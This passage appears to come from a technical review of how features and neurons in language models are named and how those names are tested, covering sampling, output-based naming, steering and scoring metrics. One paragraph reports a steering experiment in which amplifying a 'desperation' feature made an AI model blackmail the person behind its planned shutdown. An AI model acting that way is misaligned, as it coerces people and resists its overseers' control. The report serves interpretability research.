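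Individual features can gain or lose much more than the medians suggest. Given the strongest passages for one feature, the explainer wrote a name about the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", which had a detection score of 0.74. Given passages from the whole range, it wrote a clumsier name that covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff, buffs, or Buffy", which scored 0.93. The feature seems to respond largely to the letters "buff", so the strongest examples had made a low-level feature look like a high-level one.

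For another feature, the wider sample led to a much worse name. The strongest passages led to a name about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it, with a detection score of 0.89. From random passages, the explainer produced a name about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The weak firings had obscured a pattern that was obvious in the strongest passages. That could easily happen with a broad feature, whose weak firings may have no words in common. Since nobody can tell in advance which sample will work better for a feature, it makes sense to have the explainer write one name from each and test both.

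Another remedy is to sort the passages by content before writing any names. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of a feature's activations and use a program to sort them into five groups of similar texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then names each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the constructed feature's corpus has 100,000 passages, the 1,000 on which it fires are exactly the top 1%, and campaigns, strikes, petitions and lobbying might each get a group. The campaigns would then no longer hide the strikes. But the method produces five narrow names and no broad one, so somebody would still have to notice what the groups have in common.

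The method always makes five groups and names each one, even for a feature with one meaning, and five names have more chances to be right than one. Kopf and colleagues measured how well a neuron's activations separate texts written to match a name from ordinary texts, where a score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of the five names scored 0.85 on average. When they replaced the names with ones from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, so part of the 0.85 comes from having five attempts. The gap was smaller for the mean over all five names, which was 0.65 for the right neurons and 0.52 for the wrong ones.

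### Whether weak firings share the pattern

Weaker examples are only worth including if they have something in common with each other, and preferably with the strongest ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) check this without writing a name. They divide a feature's firings into ten bands by strength, take four passages from one band, and add a fifth, the intruder, on which the feature does not fire. A person or a language model then tries to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

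A name can score low because the feature has no pattern or because the explainer failed to put the pattern into words. The intruder test separates these two cases, since a reader can pass it without being able to say what the four passages share. This is useful for a broad feature that matches no everyday phrase.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest bands. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did slightly worse than the humans, but the same features were mostly easy for both, with a correlation of 0.84. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher in the strongest band than in the weakest. Even in the weakest band, it was well above chance, and it stayed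 above 75% for the clearest features, so the weak firings of these features were not just noise.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model compares the passages numerically. It found little pattern outside the strongest band and agreed much less with the human results (correlation 0.48). They suspect it gives too little weight to the marked tokens. A researcher who relied on it might wrongly discard the weaker firings.

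The intruder test shows that weak examples resemble one another, but they might share a different pattern from the strong ones. In a second experiment, the feature fired on all five passages, but four came from one band and the intruder came from another. When the four came from the strongest band and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time, so the strong examples evidently had something that the weak one often lacked. When the bands were reversed, the model did no better than chance, and in some combinations it found the strong intruder only 13% of the time.

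Paulo and Belrose found the task harder in one direction than in the other, though it should be about equally hard in both if each feature simply measured how much of one thing a passage contains. They do not settle on an explanation, but the constructed feature shows one possibility. A weak passage on lobbying is easy to pick out from four strong passages on campaigns, but a campaign passage would not stand out in a weak set, which might contain a strike, a petition, a protest and a lobbyist. This difference would appear if, for many features, the strongest examples came from a narrow part of what the feature responds to and the weaker ones were more varied.

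That reading goes beyond the evidence. Weak firings might also be more varied because some of them are noise. And the passages were only 32 tokens long, so a pattern spread over several paragraphs would not show up in any band.

### Coffee and coffins

A name based on accurate and varied examples sometimes still fails on other text. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, public SAEs and the automatic names on Neuronpedia to repeat parts of the work by Templeton and colleagues. A feature in layer 29 named "references to coffee" fired on "coffee shop" in their test text, but also on "coffin". It apparently responds to the token "coff", which "coffee" and "coffin" both contain.

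Ronge and colleagues then gave the model a sentence about a funeral that stopped just before the word for what five people had lowered. Normally the model continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. The feature therefore affects which word the model chooses but doesn't seem to affect the subject of the text, which is strange for a feature about coffee.

The paper doesn't describe the passages that the explainer saw, but the name probably arose because people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. If "coffee" were 50 times as common, 20 random passages would have only about a one in three chance of including a coffin, and the explainer might well ignore a single odd example. Random sampling would find the strikes and petitions of the constructed feature, but it doesn't reliably find a rare exception like this. Someone has to think of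 coffins and try them, which is the idea behind testing with near misses.

As with "buffer", other features in the same model respond to a piece of wording but were named for a meaning. One named for the word "Morocco" and related concepts also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Another, named "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fires just as readily on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture.

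A feature in layer 18 has a less obviously faulty name, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Wine and coffee are probably the usual words after those phrases in ordinary text, so the name describes the examples well but the trigger badly. Ronge and colleagues also found features whose names held up, including one for regret and mourning. Because they picked their cases by hand, their study shows how such names fail but not how many do.

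A name can also be too broad for its feature without any passage in the corpus showing it. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with some experience under her belt". Its automatic name was "belt". When a language model rated how well passages from the corpus matched that name, the name scored well, because the passages that activated the feature most strongly contained the word. But when a language model wrote new sentences from the name alone, they didn't reliably activate the feature.

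## Writing the name from what a feature detects and what it does

Even a perfect set of examples shows only when a feature fires. A firing feature also adds its direction to the residual stream, which changes the words the model is likely to write next. Suppose the constructed feature fires at the end of "The dockworkers voted to" and makes "strike", "protest" and "boycott" more likely. An explainer given only the passage might name the feature after workers or voting, while one given only the promoted words might name it after forms of protest. Whoever writes the name has to choose one kind of evidence or combine them.

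### Asking what type of feature it is

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, build this choice into the explainer's instructions. They name features of Gemma-2-2B that come from transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five passages with the firing tokens marked, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt that Gemma was processing. It must classify the feature as one of three types before writing anything.

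| Type | What the feature does | What the name should describe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fires on one token or a category of tokens | The token or category |
| Output | Consistently promotes a certain next token or kind of token | The next word, in the form "say X" |
| Abstract | Neither of these clearly | The kind of text, the situation or the role the feature plays in it |

The "say X" form matters when a feature fires just before the thing it concerns. One feature in the sample fires on words such as "in", "from" and "the" when a place name follows, and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". GPT-5 mini named it "say capital city", whereas an explainer that looked only at the marked tokens might have written "prepositions". A feature that fires on "capital" in texts about loans and markets got the name "capital (economics)". The instructions treat "say X" as the stronger claim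 and allow it only when the same kind of word keeps appearing after the marked token.

Most high-level features belong under "abstract", where the explainer is instructed to read around the marked words. But other lines of the same prompt discourage broad names by instructing the explainer to prefer specific labels to generic ones and to include any person or place that recurs, even in a minority of the passages. If two of five passages for the constructed feature mentioned the same senator, the senator could end up in the name. This preference suits the task Patel and colleagues had in mind, tracing how a model gets from Dallas through Texas to Austin, because "Texas" is a far more useful name there than "places".

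GPT-5 mini used a feature's name to pick its five passages out of ten, and was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct passages all came from the feature's strongest examples and the wrong ones from other features, so the name "election campaigns" could do well on this test too. The score also reflects the whole prompt, so it doesn't show how much the question about types contributed.

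Other prompts classify features differently. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells the explainer that some units are token-level, firing on a few specific words, and others are concept-level, firing on most or all words of a certain kind of sentence. This usefully warns the explainer against focusing on one word, but it leaves out features that respond to a concept and fire only at scattered positions.

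The most complete request is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which names small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer must give a one-sentence summary, a description of a typical text detailed enough for someone to write more like it, and the effect of removing the group. It judges that effect from the model's top three predictions before and after the removal, for up to 100 examples. Readers can tell which part of the result is about the text and which is about the model's behaviour. However, each example includes only the last 200 characters of the text, about 35 words, which is often too little to identify a broad feature.

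### Names based on the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried writing names from the output side alone. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final vector by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$:

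$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of a vector before this step. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then writes a name from the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $\mathbf{w}$ and the 50 with the lowest, without being given any passages.

The other method, TokenChange, runs the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random passages of 32 tokens, held the feature at a high strength, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all $N$ positions:

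$$\Delta(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\ell'_n(v)-\ell_n(v)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $n$, and $\ell'_n(v)$ is its logit with the feature held high. If the logit of "protest" rises by 2 at half of the positions and doesn't change at the rest, $\Delta$ is 1. VocabProj skips every layer between the feature and the output, while TokenChange includes their effects.

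The researchers compared these names with ordinary ones based on examples, using about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a name and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The name passed if the feature activated more strongly on average in the first five. In the output test, the researchers separately amplified the feature and two random others while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge then chose which of the three sets of continuations matched the name, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

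Names based on examples did better on the input test, and names based on promoted words did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the evidence usually beat any single method on both tests. For Gemma-2, the improvement over the next best method was 6% to 10%. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence worked better for the input test, while placing the finished names side by side worked better for the output test. Asking a language model to merge the separate names into one summary was worse than either, which is a good reason not to merge the parts of a two-part name.

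A name can be much too narrow and still do well on the input test. Given the name "election campaigns", Gemini would write five sentences about campaigns and five about other things. The constructed feature would fire on the first five, so the name would pass.

The words a feature promotes may help avoid this mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took names that had passed both tests and compared the two kinds by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B.

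| Relation between the two names | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different sides that fit together | 23% |
| The name from promoted words is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

If the constructed feature belonged in the third row, its strongest passages might all be about campaigns while its top promoted tokens included "picket", "petition" and "lobby". The namer could tell from the tokens that the feature covers more than campaigns, without finding another passage.

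In the second row, neither name is complete. One feature fires on competitive business text and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither name would suggest alone. Another feature has the example-based name "References to political events and milestones", but it promotes words about days, weeks and months. Perhaps it helps the model date political events. The example-based name could help somebody find political text, but somebody who amplified the feature to produce political text would probably get words about time instead.

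Tone is likely to be harder for these methods. A feature for sarcasm might promote "great" and "brilliant", and a reader who saw only those words would take it for a feature for sincere praise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only what the vocabulary can express. VocabProj also did worse in early layers, where much of the network lies between the feature and the output.

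The same evidence can also help find inputs that activate features with no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the output names and tokens. They got 62% of the residual-stream features to fire, but only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, a start-of-text marker and one token were enough. A prompt that short shows that the feature can fire, but it is poor evidence for a name about meaning.

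### The neuron that adds "John"

The words a feature promotes can also show what seemingly unrelated passages have in common. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to two facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, who is John by tradition. The neuron promotes "John" in both cases, but its automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

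That description comes from a procedure developed by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) explains how it works. A specially trained explainer model writes several candidate descriptions from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. A second model, the simulator, uses each candidate to predict the neuron's activations, and the candidate that gives the best predictions becomes the description. Because every step concerns when the neuron fires, mentioning "John" would help a candidate only if the word improved those predictions.

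The sign of the activation is a further trap. A neuron always writes the same vector $\mathbf{w}$, multiplied by its activation $a$:

$$\text{contribution}=a\,\mathbf{w}$$

In this kind of MLP, $a$ is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that keeps $a$ near zero when closed. For the John neuron, the gate is open only when $a$ is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. A researcher who looked up the words that $\mathbf{w}$ promotes would therefore find the words that the neuron suppresses.

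Shone and Dunlap read such vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique for finding the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. VocabProj treats a direction as if it were already at the end of the network. The J-lens instead uses Jacobians, which measure how much each later number changes when an earlier one changes slightly, and averages them over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. This average can be noisy. A revised version from October 2026, the J++ lens, fits separate maps to clusters of activations and gives little weight to the clusters with poor readouts.

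Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Many neurons whose examples seem unrelated may therefore be doing something simple each time they fire. But the "John" neuron's contribution is easy to see because it fits in one token, whereas a feature for a strained friendship might have no such word. Naming the neuron "John" would also mislead people searching for text, because they would expect it to fire wherever that name occurs. In Patel and colleagues' format, a better name would be "say John", followed by the two contexts.

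### One name or several

One name is enough for the John neuron, although it seems to need two. Other units may need more than one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of naming among several language-model agents. GPT-4o first writes a few rough explanations from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, keeping every plausible clue. It then splits these explanations into sentences that each state one condition for firing. A program groups sentences with similar meanings, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft name.

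The last stage improves each draft. A simulator reads the draft and predicts the neuron's activations on text that the explainer didn't use. The draft's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o takes the earlier versions and their scores, writes eight new candidates and keeps the best one.

The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 at every layer tested, for example from 0.54 to 0.62 at layer 9 of Gemma. Because this compares the same names before and after refinement, it shows that feedback helps, but not that several names predict better than one.

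The groups consist of sentences, not passages, so their number depends partly on GPT-4o's phrasing. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama ended up with six names, all about computer code. Three of them concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment and could easily be one name. The procedure also seems to have lost a meaning, since one of the original explanations was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and none of the six names mentions them.

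A second neuron shows how splitting can miss a broader idea. An earlier method described it as firing on certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave it three names: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These names describe one idea at three levels of generality. The cities in the earlier description are all college towns, as is Rolla, so "college towns" would be a good first name to test, but neither method produced it.

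It is worth trying to write one name that covers all of the constructed feature's groups before settling for a list, because separate names, like PRISM's, would leave the shared idea unnamed. The attempt fails if the only name that fits is so broad that it also covers most text on which the feature does not activate. "People taking political action" is narrow enough, unlike "people doing things".

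Another option is to divide the unit instead of its description. *DUNE* (2026) replaces a neuron with smaller subunits that may be easier to name. One neuron in a small Gemma 3 model responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and its description scored 0.64. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93, so a unit with a high-scoring description can still have more than one kind of trigger. DUNE split each of these neurons into 24 subunits, which gives clearer patterns but many more names to keep track of.

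Overlap between features is another clue to how broad a name should be. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) orders SAE features so that, roughly, a narrower feature lies below a broader one that fires on the same tokens and others. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN lie below one for news media. Among pairs whose upper feature was still fairly specific, firing on less than 1% of tokens, 70% passed a test of whether the lower concept is a kind of the upper one. Finding separate features for strikes and campaigns below the constructed feature would favour the broader name.

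In the same study, upper, lower and isolated features were about equally easy to explain when matched for how much they fire. This is mildly encouraging for broad features, although the matching removes the difference in size that might make some of them harder to explain. The study also found rules for 79% of a random set of features, but only 26% passed a test on new data. A rule usually described the core of what a feature responds to and missed the rest.

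### Agents that experiment before they write

Two passages can read very differently and still play the same part in a network's computation, so Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by their causes and effects. They trace which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later parts of the network used it, then cluster the patterns into what they call modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Whoever names the neuron still uses the text, but counts its meanings by these modes.

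Language-model agents then run experiments on the neuron and write a description. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions for neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in four ways:

- For detection, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Mode classification concerns the different modes within a neuron, which a single yes-or-no prediction about firing would hide.
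- For simulation, the judge predicted the activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting the predicted values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron.
- For input synthesis, the judge wrote new text from the description. This text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

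The simulation figure is the most unusual because it measures whether a description predicts a neuron's firings well enough for the model to run on those predictions. Suppose removing a neuron raises the model's loss by 0.010, and the test allows at most 0.008 of this to be recovered. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 would lower the loss by about 0.006. A description that predicted strong firings at the wrong tokens would recover much less.

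The other two figures are easier to achieve than they look. Random text rarely resembles a feature's real triggers, so a narrow or slightly misplaced name can still score well on detection. Input synthesis shows only that the description contains something that strongly activates the neuron. Given the name "election campaigns", an agent could write a frantic paragraph about polling day that activates the constructed feature more strongly than any earlier text, without learning that the feature also responds to strikes. These headline results also combine neurons of all kinds, so they don't measure broad ones separately.

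Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong firings by showing that the model depends on them most. For each token, they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons the model used and raise the loss by only 2.9%. As inneratom-ai points out, that figure comes from one model. With the same limit on the loss, the Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in the original model. A description of only the strongest firings might therefore leave out more of what matters in the Gemma 3 models. This is a serious concern, especially for broad units if their weaker firings are the varied ones, but nobody has yet repeated the naming tests across all these models.

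### Testing a name by changing the model

A name that describes effects makes a prediction: change the feature, and the model's writing should change in a certain way. The usual experiment is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one counteracts it. Researchers can also hold the feature at a fixed value, or switch it off to see what the model does without it.

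In 2023, Jing Huang and other researchers tested the names that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that changing the neurons had little or no effect on the concepts in their names, a result that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite as a reason for their own work. Even the most confident names were wrong in many cases about when the neurons fired, so the study couldn't show whether names that predict firing well also predict effects. The later comparison gives clearer evidence, because names based on examples did better on the input test but usually worse on the output test.

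In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave an example in which both the inputs and the promoted words are misleading. They asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the features that fired had similar top examples, mostly code about the colour green, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The two features influence different features later in the network. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The one that seemed to have no effect connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A steering experiment may therefore fail only because the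 prompt was the wrong one for testing that feature.

They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely, with different amounts of evidence. The error for a correct feature ranked $r$th out of $n$ is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guesses.

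| Evidence about each feature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard examples were barely better than guessing. Promoted words added almost nothing. The later features helped more, but in a group of five the correct member would still rank between second and third on average. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten groups. The groups were also deliberately made difficult by requiring their members to look alike, so the result doesn't mean that examples are this uninformative about an ordinary feature.

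In the case most relevant to high-level names, the researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person, while amplifying the others had no effect. Only that feature had connections suggesting that the model was acting on desperation. The others connected to features for discussing it. The label "desperation" fits all of them but leaves out this difference, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

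### Why successful steering does not prove a name

Names that cover both what a feature detects and what it does can be useful for controlling a model. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen from both kinds of evidence steer models about as well as trained methods do. But changing a unit's activation can have a striking effect without showing what the unit normally does.

*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from the anonymous Neuron Persona Library project, carried this to an extreme. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B individually, once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

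Naming that neuron "smallpox" would be rash. The pushes began at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector. If such a push is at right angles to the original vector, it makes up 61% of the squared length of the result, so the later layers mainly process the push. The library's makers reduced the strength only when a reply became incoherent. Reruns reproduced 536 of the 580 clear personas, but repeating an artificial effect doesn't show that it is the neuron's normal function. The test of identity also relied on a single, rather leading prompt, "Who are you?"

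Steering also doesn't show what triggers a feature, as with the features that made a model safer but only marked a position. The output may also fit several names. If amplifying the constructed feature produced a story about a rally, a judge would match it just as easily to "election campaigns", "public protest" or "political action", especially if the alternatives came from two random features, such as ones about cookery and punctuation.

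A better experiment would keep the feature within the strengths it reaches on ordinary text and use passages for which the rival names lead to different predictions. In the sentence about the dockworkers, the name "election campaigns" gives no reason to expect that suppressing the feature would have any effect. If suppressing it there made "strike" less likely, and suppressing it in a report about lobbying made "senator" less likely, the broader name would have passed a test that the narrower one fails. The same suppression should not change the probability of "strike" in a report about bowling.

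## Scoring a name by what it predicts

Suppression experiments like these need prompts designed separately for each feature. Researchers with thousands of names to check usually run a test that takes less work, in which a scorer reads the name and predicts when the feature fires. The three common versions differ in what the scorer predicts, and this matters a lot when the evidence for a feature is spread over a passage.

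### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation for the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the name and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the true strengths $a_t$, taken over every token $t$ of all the test passages:

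$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true strengths, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The scale doesn't matter, so predictions from 0 to 10 can still score 1 against strengths from 0 to 500.

Paulo and colleagues developed two simpler tests with yes-or-no answers, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole, unmarked passages and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, every passage has some marked tokens, and the scorer judges whether they fit the name. The marked tokens are the ones that make the feature fire in some passages, but not in the rest.

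Researchers often score both tests by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{firing passages accepted}}{\text{all firing passages}}+\frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

For fuzzing, correctly marked passages take the place of firing ones. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of passage equal weight even if the test has more of one. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open naming procedure, described an early version of detection in July 2024 that used 50 firing passages and 20 others. A scorer that accepted every passage would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

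Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 passages.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | 100,000 features with Llama 70B | 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
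| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Prices have changed since then, but the ratios are still informative. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two tests, and about thirty times as much when the scorer predicts one token at a time. The cheaper form of simulation also needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models don't provide. By the same estimates, even testing a name by detection costs nearly thirty times as much as writing it.

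### Which test suits a broad feature

Suppose a test has ten passages of ten tokens each. A feature fires on one token in five of the passages, always with the same strength, and nowhere in the other five. A scorer identifies all five firing passages but not the firing token in each, so it predicts the same strength for every token in those passages. Its detection score is perfect, but its simulation score is 0.23. If it instead picks one wrong token in each firing passage, its simulation score is −0.05.

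This is a serious disadvantage for a broad feature. In the passage about the petition, the feature might fire on "boxes" or "steps", and no sensible name would tell a scorer which. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the general limit. If a scorer predicts one value for each whole passage, its simulation score can't exceed

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between passages}}{\text{total variance}}},$$

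where the first variance is what remains after replacing every token's strength with the average of its passage. For 400 GPT-2 neurons from the 2023 project, $\eta$ averages 0.288. GPT-4's own simulation scores average 0.160, so perfect knowledge of the passage averages, with nothing about individual tokens, would have beaten them.

Fuzzing has a similar problem. If "boxes" is marked, a scorer could reasonably decide that boxes are not an instance of "people taking political action". Paulo and colleagues also point out the opposite risk, that a name describing the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. "Containers" might be such a name if the feature often fired on boxes.

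Detection is the best fit of the three because the scorer only has to recognise the kind of passage. But the passage has to be long enough to contain the evidence, and the usual 32 tokens are often too few. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a version designed for features that have one strength for a whole piece of text. The scorer reads eight pieces of 128 tokens and selects those whose overall content matches the name. It is told not to look for a single trigger word. The same format could work for an ordinary feature if a passage counted as a positive example whenever the feature fires on any of its tokens.

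Longer passages also make simulation harder, since there are more tokens to choose from. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. For the same 43 features, Jev's average simulation score was about 0.47 on 17-token passages and 0.38 on 64-token ones. A broad feature's name that needs testing on longer passages could therefore score lower than a narrow feature's name tested on short ones, even if both names were equally good.

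Some evidence favours fuzzing. When people rated how well 81 names fitted about 700 passages, their ratings correlated most strongly with the fuzzing scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the top rating was reserved for names that describe "the activation of the tokens", which probably favoured the two token-level tests. The comparison also doesn't separate broad features from narrow ones.

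None of the three tests suits a name for what a feature makes the model do, such as "say capital city". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation but has no simple description of when it fires, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they propose intervention scoring. This measures how much easier the name is to guess from text the model writes with the feature amplified than from its normal text.

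### Scoring "election campaigns"

A detection score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Suppose an explainer names the constructed feature "election campaigns". If the test takes its firing passages only from the strongest examples, they are all about campaigns, and the scorer accepts 100% of them. It also rejects 98% of other passages chosen at random, so the name's balanced accuracy is 0.99. If the firing passages come from the feature's full range, some are about strikes, petitions and lobbying. The scorer then accepts only 40% of the firing passages, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.69.

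The name "politics" does much better on the full range. The scorer accepts 98% of the passages where the feature fires and rejects 97% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.975. But the name is too broad, because it also covers opinion polls, biographies of ministers and explanations of how a parliament works.

Two standard measures separate these mistakes. Recall is the share of firing passages that a name accepts, and precision is the share of accepted passages that fire. A name that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. Balanced accuracy includes recall directly, but it replaces precision with the share of other passages rejected. If the feature fires on a share $f$ of all passages, the two are related by

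$$\text{precision}=\frac{f\cdot\text{recall}}{f\cdot\text{recall}+(1-f)(1-\text{share rejected})}.$$

The constructed feature fires on 1,000 passages in a corpus of 100,000, so $f$ is 0.01. The name "politics" fits 980 of these passages, but it also fits 2,970 (3%) of the other 99,000, so its precision is 980 out of 3,950, or 25%. The last row of the table adds an unspecified better name that fits slightly fewer of the firing passages but only 1% of the others.

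| Name | Firing passages in the test | Recall in the test | Others rejected | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Election campaigns" | Strongest only | 100% | 98% | 0.99 | 17% |
| "Election campaigns" | Full range | 40% | 98% | 0.69 | 17% |
| "Politics" | Full range | 98% | 97% | 0.975 | 25% |
| A better name | Full range | 95% | 99% | 0.97 | 49% |

"Politics" scores slightly higher than the better name, even though the feature doesn't fire on three quarters of the passages "politics" accepts. The small difference between rejecting 97% and 99% amounts to 1,980 passages, nearly twice as many as the feature fires on.

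### The "don't stop" feature

The best-known real example is a neuron that Leo Gao found during the 2023 project. It fires at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a name covering every "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method depended far more on recall than on precision.

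The arithmetic is the same as for "politics". Suppose "stop" occurs in one passage in 2,000 and the test includes 50 random passages. The chance that none of the 50 contains the word is about 98%. In that case, the scorer correctly predicts that the neuron fires on "stop" in the firing passages, and the test includes no "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it. If nine in ten uses of "stop" lack those words, the name has a precision of about 10%, but the test can't reveal it.

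EleutherAI also uses a version of this feature to illustrate the opposite mistake, a name so narrow that it allows only "don't stop". That name would have high precision but would miss the related phrases. A test with firing passages from the full range would probably include some of those phrases and so reveal the mistake. Other passages chosen at random very rarely reveal that a name is too broad. Most scores therefore penalise narrow names more reliably than broad ones.

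Gao and colleagues warn that this gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. If the constructed feature fired on one passage in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the precision of "politics" would fall from 25% to about 0.3%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.975. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2024 that they often found names that were too broad. For instance, a feature named "flower" might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

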